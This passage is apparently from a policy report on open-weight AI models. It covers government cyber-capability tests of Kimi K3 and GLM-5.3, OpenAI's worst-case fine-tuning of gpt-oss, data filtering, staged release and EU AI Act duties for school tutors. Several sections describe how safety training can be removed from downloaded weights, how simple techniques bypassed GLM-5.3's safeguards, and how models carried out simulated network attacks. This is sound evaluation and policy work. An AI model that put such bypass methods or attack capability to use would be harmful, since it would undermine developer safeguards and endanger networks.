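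None of this works on a downloaded copy, because the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

Training a model to refuse still has some value because it stops casual users who would not bother to remove the safeguard. It is much less useful against a determined criminal.

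### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. Showing that criminals could misuse a model is not enough to show that its release did harm, because they may already have had something just as useful.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied this idea in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It compared their risks with those of closed models and other technology. It did not find enough evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The NTIA's method can still be applied in 2026, but its conclusion can't simply be carried over, because the best open-weight models in 2024 were far less capable than Kimi K3.

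The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* includes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

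On a separate set of 41 tasks, the models had to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, getting the target to run any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

Someone who could already download GLM-5.2 therefore gained about six steps from Kimi K3. The closed models did much better, but the testers had switched off the safeguards on them, which ordinary customers can't do. For a criminal, the fair comparison is between Kimi K3 and whatever help a closed service fails to block, which is harder to measure. The simulated network also had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so reaching step 17 in the test doesn't show that a model could get that far against a bank.

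Price also affects marginal risk, because a cheaper model can increase the number of attacks even if it adds no new ability. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at this simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but someone with $85 could run it about 70 times.

The concept has a flaw when developers apply it to one release at a time, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. If the next two open-weight models after Kimi K3 each gained another six steps over the one before, the second would reach step 29 and match the best closed models of July 2026. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release had added only a little. A regulator would also need to compare new models with a fixed starting point, because otherwise no single assessment would show the total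 increase in risk.

How much harm a model adds also depends on its surroundings. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from a company that publishes its own models' weights, recommends assessing whether defenders are ready as well as whether the model is safe. The company proposes releasing models in stages while defences improve, because nobody can reverse the final step.

### Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3

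In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face had used. The company had deliberately trained it to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known vulnerabilities and nearly matched it at exploiting them.

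Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to complete security checks and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. That limit could last only as long as people had to use the model through Z.ai, because nobody checks the identity of a person running a downloaded copy.

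Anthropic published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, after the weights had come out. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete, working attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, and acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

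The model's ability matters more than the failure rates of its safeguards, because a person with the weights could have retrained GLM-5.3 even if it had resisted every one of those techniques. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, the gap of six could easily be chance. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

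Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the outside tests are important, and they broadly agree that the model was unusually capable:

- CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues note.
- The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that no openly available model had done better in the firm's tests.
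- Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The model completed 3 scenarios at least once, but it never completed the other 10. Anthropic's critics also raised the more basic question of whether anyone had been harmed.

### Evidence from real attacks

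Some early doubts about the alarm relied on Kimi K3's results, which are weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, since GLM-5.3 did far better in later tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, for example, suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result in the July tests.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, had a better objection. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert is not neutral, since Interconnects AI signed the industry letter, but his observation was accurate and weakened the case for a ban.

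The lack of attributed attacks could not settle whether the model had caused harm, because attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer. Investigators may find a break-in and never learn which model the attackers used.

By the end of October, Lambert (2026) was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just reported a large theft. Lambert doesn't treat the theft as good evidence of a new danger, since criminals have robbed cryptocurrency companies for years. Lambert also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working.

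AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their own defence. A school can keep its software up to date without knowing which models attackers use.

### The lag behind closed models

When a closed model appears before an open-weight model of similar ability, defenders have a chance to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

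Estimates of the lag depend on the date and on what the testers measure:

- In July, AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short tasks and one almost seven months older on long simulated attacks.
- CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model four months older, and its overall ability similar to that of one six months older.
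- In late July, Perrigo gave three to six months as the common view of the overall gap.
- In October, MIT Technology Review reported that the top eight models on one leaderboard were all closed, but that open models trailed by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor*.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched that model about four months later, at the short end of AISI's range, so defenders should probably plan for a four-month lag.

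The same short lag is mostly good for schools. A district can get the privacy and permanence of published weights while giving up only a few months of progress, a difference few pupils would notice in a lesson on fractions.

### Restricting models by country or by ability

In July, American officials reportedly considered a ban on Chinese models. Such a ban would make companies that use Kimi K3 less dependent on a Chinese supplier, but it would not address Amodei's worry, because a criminal could still download the model. Governments have more influence before a model's release, through the chips developers need to train it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can work only at the right points, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

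Whether models are restricted by country or by ability matters a great deal for education. Amodei wants tests for "sufficiently capable" models wherever they come from, and welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models built by startups and universities. Confucius3-Math and OmniEdu would very probably qualify for an exemption, although Amodei does not say how capable a model must be to need testing.

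A rule based on nationality could cover both. Depending on how it treated adapted models, it could also cover tutors made in other countries, such as the British Astro-edu and the offline tutor for African schools, which use Alibaba's weights. Even a ban that applied only to companies could affect classrooms, since most schools would depend on a company to supply a tutor. The political slant of Chinese models is a reason for schools to test them before using them in history lessons, but a poor reason to prohibit a small tutor that solves equations.

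### Small tutors and large general models

The evidence about hacking comes from large general models and hardly applies to a small mathematics tutor such as Confucius3-Math. A criminal who can download GLM-5.3 has no reason to choose the tutor instead, so releasing it probably adds almost no risk of serious crime. A school still has to check the tutor's answers and its behaviour with children, but withholding Kimi K3 would not reduce those risks to pupils.

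A model's small size is only temporarily reassuring, because developers can use distillation to transfer abilities from large models to small ones. If a small model two years from now could do what GLM-5.3 does today, it would need the same scrutiny, even if it were labeled a tutor. So would an education product built by fine-tuning a very large model. Training Kimi K3 to give hints would not by itself remove its ability to attack a network, so any exemption should depend on tests of what the finished model can do.

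Schools may well want the large general models too. Kimi K3 beat the closed models on most of the benchmarks in the OmniEdu paper, and an earlier Kimi model did well as a tutor for adults. But few schools could run Kimi K3 themselves. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about a hundred times the size of Confucius3-Math at one byte per weight. A district would rent the model from a hosting company or share a large server with others.

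Either arrangement restores some of the controls that a downloaded model lacks. Whoever runs the server can require pupils to log in, filter their requests and close the account of a sixteen-year-old who asks for help breaking into the school's records. The tests of Kimi K3 suggest that the filter would be necessary, since the model's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The district would have to provide and pay for the controls that a closed provider would otherwise run, and they would not cover copies of the model running elsewhere.

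## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: precautions before release

The filters and logins that a school district puts around Kimi K3 protect only the district's own server. To reduce the danger from other copies, a developer has to act before it publishes the weights. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. In October 2026, Moonshot instead removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

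### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the risk of misuse by counting how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that such tests examine the released version, which a serious attacker would retrain before using it.

The OpenAI team therefore simulated an attack on a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to almost zero while preserving its general ability. Then they trained it further in biology and hacking. They did not test AI self-improvement,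 the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be far from a worrying level.

OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology, for example, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below "High" in both fields, so the team used o3 as the main comparison.

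| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Practice with a web browser and specialist questions | Practice puzzles that involve breaking into a test system |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | No better on any test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, often narrowly | Not compared |

The open-weight models in the biology comparison were DeepSeek's updated R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Even the worsened copy of gpt-oss fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

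The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. On OpenAI's practice networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures had little to do with security, since the model wasted time on slow commands or dropped a promising approach too early. The team estimated that an attacker would have to run it 367 times on each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

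OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk, and released it.

### Checks on OpenAI's conclusion

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the worsened copies did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's updated R1 with web browsing. These results are slightly more worrying than those from OpenAI's own tests, in which the copy mostly trailed o3. The evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also gave OpenAI feedback.

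*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls OpenAI's approach sensible on its face but objects that the company used its own framework and had no external oversight. OpenAI did publish its testing, so critics could examine it. The paper adds that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing any comparable test.

The comparison with other open-weight models has biases in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them. But they may also have missed the real worst case for gpt-oss. They were one capable team with limited time, their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

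For hacking, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it did not measure how much the release added to what people could do with other open-weight models. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, later published figures showing that the ordinary gpt-oss scored higher than DeepSeek's updated R1 on two hacking tests. This suggests that the release somewhat raised the level of hacking ability available in open-weight models, though it doesn't make gpt-oss a serious threat.

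### What has changed since August 2025

In OpenAI's study, no model could get through a practice network without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed the British and American institutes' simulated attack once. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the testers judged that, if someone directed it and gave it a way in, the model was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". Many school networks would fit that description.

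After being retrained for hacking, gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses as an agent, and developers have since worked hard on such weaknesses. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K3 scored 13% in independent testing and its successor scored 67%. Retraining such a model for hacking might well achieve much more than it did with gpt-oss.

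The method is still sound, but its reassuring result applies only to one model in one month. Being weaker than o3 is also no longer very reassuring, because it shows only that criminals already had something as good. Wallace and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing security data

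Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and service on 23 October 2026. The model is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Its ability to find and exploit software flaws grew with that training, although Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking tool. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the ability to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

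Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security data included. In each task used for the comparison, the model received a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing.

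| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the data cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which might delay an attacker but would rarely stop one who can try again.

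Moonshot's stated aim is also modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot believes it met this aim because closed models that had been public for at least three months still did better. By that standard, a developer may publish a very capable hacking model as long as a closed one is more capable, even though the closed one has filters and staff watching for misuse.

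Independent tests confirm that the released model is much better at hacking than Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the overall hacking index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 41% for Kimi K3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 57%. The DeepSeek model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, so whether K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than earlier open-weight models depends on which test one trusts.

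#### The cost to ordinary programming

Leaving security data out of training does not appear to have seriously harmed Kimi K3.1 Pro's programming ability, a possible concern for schools that want to teach programming with it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 61.2% on a set of long programming tasks, compared with 55.95% for Kimi K3. In Moonshot's own run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the new model scored 65.7%, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

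These figures don't show how much the cuts reduced the model's programming ability, however, because they compare it with its predecessor and its rivals. The unfiltered version might have scored 62% on the long programming tasks, or 70%. Moonshot has both versions and could settle the question by publishing the unfiltered version's programming scores alongside its hacking scores.

Some loss would be unsurprising in lessons on computer security. A pupil who asks why a login page is unsafe needs to learn how someone could break it, and an attacker needs much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for data filtering. The overlap probably also explains why Moonshot's cuts had so little effect, since a model that understands programs well enough to repair them has learned most of what it needs to find their flaws.

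### Why filtering worked better in biology

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, is the best evidence that filtering can work. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a second model to judge most of those. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training but removed many harmless documents.

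The filtered models knew far less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as before on unrelated ones. Someone with a model's weights can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, but these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods applied after pretraining are far less resistant. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025), one of the researchers, estimates that the best of these methods withstand a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at most.

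OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, with little apparent effect. It removed hazardous documents and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet with its refusals trained away, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest, judging by o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving.

| | gpt-oss | *Deep Ignorance* | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
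| Subject | Biology | Biology | Hacking |
| When the filtering took place | Pretraining | Pretraining | Mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| How much went | Hazardous documents, and about half of several datasets | Nearly everything the filter flagged | Security data from both stages |
| Effect | None that the team could detect | Large, and hard to reverse | 9.5 points on one test |

Much of the difference between the two biology cases probably comes from how thoroughly the training data was filtered. A model trained on half the textbooks on a subject may be nearly as capable in that subject as one trained on all of them. This is hard to confirm because developers seldom publish how much they removed, as Casper and colleagues complain.

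The timing of Moonshot's precautions may matter for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already finished pretraining, so the weights still contained whatever the model had learned about security from the open web. Moonshot has not reported how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost 9.5 points. Moonshot, or anyone else with enough computing power, could find out by combining the two companies' methods, retraining the released model on security tasks and measuring how soon it reached 90.5%.

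Even after thorough filtering, the *Deep Ignorance* models could use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and a model with a web browser can look it up itself. In OpenAI's biology tests, browsing accounted for much of the improvement in the copy trained to be more dangerous. Filtering is therefore most useful when the missing information is hard to find with a web search.

Casper and colleagues conclude from recent studies that removing a whole technical field from the training data can give lasting protection, but that removing toxic text, or examples of a model complying with harmful requests, does not. The second finding is more relevant to schools because it concerns how a model behaves. Although the Apertus team filtered out toxic text before training, a supplier that fine-tunes Apertus into a tutor still has to check how the tutor talks to children.

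### Staged release

A developer can also publish in stages, first offering the model as a service and releasing the weights later. In the meantime it can see how people use the model, correct faults and reconsider releasing the weights. Moonshot waited 11 days between the two stages with Kimi K3 and 12 days with K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the latter release on 5 November. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for further safety tests without offering it to the public first.

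Delaying a release helps only if bad test results can still change the plan. The British and American institutes published their worrying findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. On the day it launched K3.1 Pro, before any outsider had tested the model, the company announced the latest date by which it would release the weights. Moonshot would have been more convincing if it had said which test results would make it postpone the release.

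Developers can also release weights more cautiously. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some weights might be available only to verified users and for approved purposes. A ministry of education could hold such a copy for its schools, but every additional holder makes a leak more likely, and a leaked model is as public as one released openly. Casper's talk describes a split release, in which the developer publishes most of the network's layers and runs the rest on its own servers, so it could refuse service to anyone who misuses the model. But the school would lose most of what it wanted from open weights, because the tutor would no longer work offline and data derived from pupils' messages would have to leave the school.

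For a school tutor, a simpler first stage would be a term in a few classrooms. The developer would run the tutor for them, collect the mistakes teachers report, fix what it can, and then publish the weights with a list of those that remain. Nobody would need to verify users' identities, and the delay would do other schools very little harm.

### What a licence can do

A licence sets the legal conditions for using the weights. Confucius3-Math has the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. According to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the company wrote its own licence for that model. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the licence for Kimi K3 as restrictive. Any restriction on what people may use a model for conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

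A licence can't stop someone determined to misuse a model. To enforce it, the developer has to learn of the violation, identify the person responsible and sue in a court with power over them. Someone who plans to break into a hospital's network is already risking prison, so the threat of a lawsuit won't deter them, and they will run the model privately without signing anything in their real name. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had openly advertised removing the safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues mention hundreds made from gpt-oss alone.

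A company that sells AI tutors to schools, unlike an anonymous user, can't easily hide which model it uses, and it has contracts to lose. A licence could require the company to pass on the developer's warnings, name the base model and report what it changed. These conditions would help a head teacher who wants to know what is inside a product, though they would not have stopped any attack discussed so far.

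### Precautions for a small school tutor

OpenAI's full worst-case test makes little sense for a model like Confucius3-Math. Youdao spent about $26,000 on training, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of a million dollars or more. That attacker would start from a stronger model anyway. Most developers of school tutors also can't filter hazardous subjects out of the pretraining data, because they start from weights that Alibaba or Meta has already trained.

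Their likely failures are more ordinary. A tutor may no longer refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, or may explain fractions wrongly for a year while users have nobody to report the error to. The list below synthesizes the cases and studies discussed so far. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

1. **Check the inherited safeguards.** The developer gives the same harmful requests to the base model and the finished tutor and publishes both results. If the tutor does worse, a small set of safety examples may repair it, as it did in Yong and Bach's experiment. The developer should repeat the check on every compressed version it publishes, since compression brought refusals back in Perplexity's retrained R1 and could just as well remove some.
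2. **Rehearse an ordinary adaptation.** OpenAI's idea works on a small scale if the developer imitates a careless supplier instead of a criminal. It fine-tunes a copy on a few hundred harmless worksheets and runs the safety requests again. If the refusals collapse, the model card should warn anyone who plans to adapt the tutor.
3. **Test with children's questions.** The tests should be in the languages the pupils use, both with an instruction that gives the child's age and without it. The second result shows what happens when a supplier forgets the instruction or a pupil deletes it.
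4. **Publish error rates.** The questions must be ones the developer kept out of training, and the model card should give their number as well as the score. A tutor that gets 30 out of 30 right could still be wrong up to 10% of the time. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 questions without a single mistake.
5. **Name a maintainer.** A teacher who finds a fault needs a working address, and schools need to know how long somebody will answer it. The maintainer can publish corrections and write to everyone who left an email address, as the Apertus team is able to do.

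Most of these precautions are cheap. Running a few thousand test questions would cost about a dollar at Youdao's estimated price, though people would have to write good questions in each language and read some of the answers. The last item is harder for a volunteer, who may lose interest or change jobs. Such a developer could still share the model as an experiment and warn schools on the first line of the model card that nobody maintains it and that it isn't ready for pupils.

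None of the school tutors described earlier meets every item on the list. Youdao, for example, did not test safety, and Astro-edu's model card has no working address for safeguarding concerns.

The list suits models that can do little harm outside the classroom, but a model's size won't always indicate how much harm it can do. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach the "High" level if progress continues at its current pace. A developer who builds a tutor on such a model would also need to run a worst-case test, even if the lessons are simple.

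## The EU AI Act: who answers for an open model used in a school

Most precautions before release are voluntary. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes some legal duties, which depend on who supplies a model and what a school uses it for.

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has separate rules for models and systems. A system is a product built around a model, such as a tutoring app. The provider of a model or system is whoever develops or commissions it and supplies it in the EU under their own name, even for free. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer. If a company builds a tutor on Alibaba's weights and sells it to a school, Alibaba is the model's provider, the company is the system's provider, and the school is the deployer.

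### What an open licence changes

The Act's duties for models apply only to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. MzansiLM-Tutor, with 125 million weights, almost certainly falls below that compute threshold, so these duties would not apply to it.

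*Article 53*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, waives two documentation duties for models with a free and open-source licence and public weights. A related article waives the duty to appoint a representative in the EU.

| Duty of the model's provider | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
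| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The exemption rests on the idea that an open release already makes a model transparent. The Commission accepts that this is not true of training data, so the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory.

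A provider loses the exemption if it:

- forbids commercial use or redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users;
- charges for the model, or offers it only on its own paid or ad-funded platform;
- withholds the weights, the architecture or information about how to use the model;
- releases a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations.

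Offering optional paid support does not end the exemption, but requiring personal data for access can, unless the data are used only for the model's security. This could affect Apertus, whose users must give an email address. Losing the exemption would change little for its developers, who already publish most of the documentation, but as a Swiss team they might need a representative in the EU.

AI models used as school tutors rarely come near the threshold for systemic risk. By the Commission's formula, training Qwen2.5-14B took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 15% of the threshold, and training the larger Apertus 1.0 took about 63% of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

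Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025, such as Qwen2.5, have until August 2027 to comply. If they can no longer recover some information about the training data, they may leave it out and explain why.

A school could learn from a summary what kinds of material a model was trained on, but an auditor could not use the summary to search that material the way researchers can search the Apertus data.

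### When an adapter becomes a provider

Youdao, Perplexity and the OmniEdu team each modified a model that someone else had trained. The Act does not specify when this makes a developer the provider of the modified model, so the Commission's guidelines propose a rule of thumb. The developer becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

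An adaptation like Youdao's falls far short. Suppose the original model has 14 billion weights and its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula allows six calculations per weight per token:

$$6 \times (14\times10^{9}) \times (18\times10^{12}) \approx 1.5\times10^{24}$$

Suppose also that the adaptation takes 13,000 GPU-hours on chips that can do 989 trillion calculations a second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100, and that they average 35% of that speed:

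$$13{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (989\times10^{12}) \times 0.35 \approx 1.6\times10^{22}$$

The ratio is about 1%. It rises to 1.5% at the 50% utilisation in the Commission's examples, and to 3% if the chips always run at full speed. The true figure is probably lower, because for a model without systemic risk only calculations that contribute directly to updating the weights count, and much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts. To reach a third, someone adapting the model would need about 400,000 GPU-hours at 35% utilisation, which would cost roughly $800,000 at $2 an hour.

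If the original developer does not disclose how much computation went into a model and an adapter can't estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk falls to a third of 10²³ calculations. This is a fifteenth of the limit for the 14-billion-weight model above. Youdao's adaptation would still be under the limit, but it would use about half of it instead of a thirtieth.

Under this rule, Youdao is not the provider of a new general-purpose model, so the Act does not require it to publish a summary of its 330,000 school problems. Yet those problems turned a general reasoning model into one for Chinese schools. If Youdao had crossed the threshold, its duties would have covered only the adaptation, but it would have had to publish that summary.

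The amount of computation used to adapt a model is also a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. In the experiments described earlier, training on a handful of examples could make a model censor a topic or stop refusing harmful requests. Either change could matter a lot in a classroom, and both would use a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission's rule spares those who adapt a model with little computation from paperwork, but a school can't use it to decide whether an adapted model needs new tests.

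### Which school uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system "high-risk", and four of them concern education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning pupils to one;
- evaluating what pupils have learned;
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can enter;
- monitoring pupils for forbidden behaviour during tests.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 56*, the Act singles out these uses chiefly because the decisions involved can shape a person's education and career. The Act exempts open-source systems only if they are not high-risk, do nothing it prohibits and fall outside its transparency rules.

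The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The Commission's *Education and vocational training* page lists software that watches pupils for cheating in an exam and software that proposes exam marks as high-risk. Software that checks homework for plagiarism is not high-risk, and a program that only averages marks teachers have already given can qualify for an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Such exemptions do not apply to a system that profiles individuals, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about them.

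The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An AI tutor that used a webcam to infer whether a pupil was bored would therefore break the ban, whatever its licence. Detecting tiredness would not, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. A tutor that offers an easier problem when a pupil types "I hate this" probably falls outside the ban, since it uses only the text.

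The ban already applies, but the duties for high-risk school systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late.

Systems already on the market when the duties start do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A state school that buys an exam grader in 2027 might therefore use it for almost three years without these protections. Its supplier would also have a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that made the marking fairer.

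### One model in three products

Suppose a small Belgian company downloads an open 14-billion-parameter model such as Confucius3-Math and builds three products for a state secondary school, all using the same weights.

| | Homework helper | Adaptive tutor | Exam grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Answers questions and gives hints | Scores exercises and chooses the next one | Proposes marks that count towards final grades |
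| High-risk? | No | Disputed, but yes if its scores affect grades or placement | Yes |
| The company's duties | Tell pupils they are using AI, mark the output as AI-generated, and help its own staff understand AI | The same, plus the exam grader's duties if high-risk | The same, plus manage risks, document and test the system, allow human oversight, certify compliance and report serious incidents |
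| The school's duties | Help its staff understand AI | The same, plus the exam grader's duties if high-risk | The same, plus follow the instructions, assign a trained person to oversee the system, keep logs, tell pupils and assess the effect on their rights |

The original model's provider has the same duties in each case, namely a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

#### The homework helper

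The AI Act does not require anyone to show that the homework helper explains fractions correctly, gives hints instead of answers, or refuses harmful requests. Data-protection and consumer law still apply, but the failures described in earlier sections could all occur in a product that complies with the Act.

#### The adaptive tutor

The tutor marks each exercise, estimates whether the pupil has understood fractions, and chooses the next problem. It seems to fit the description in Annex III exactly. The annex, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process".

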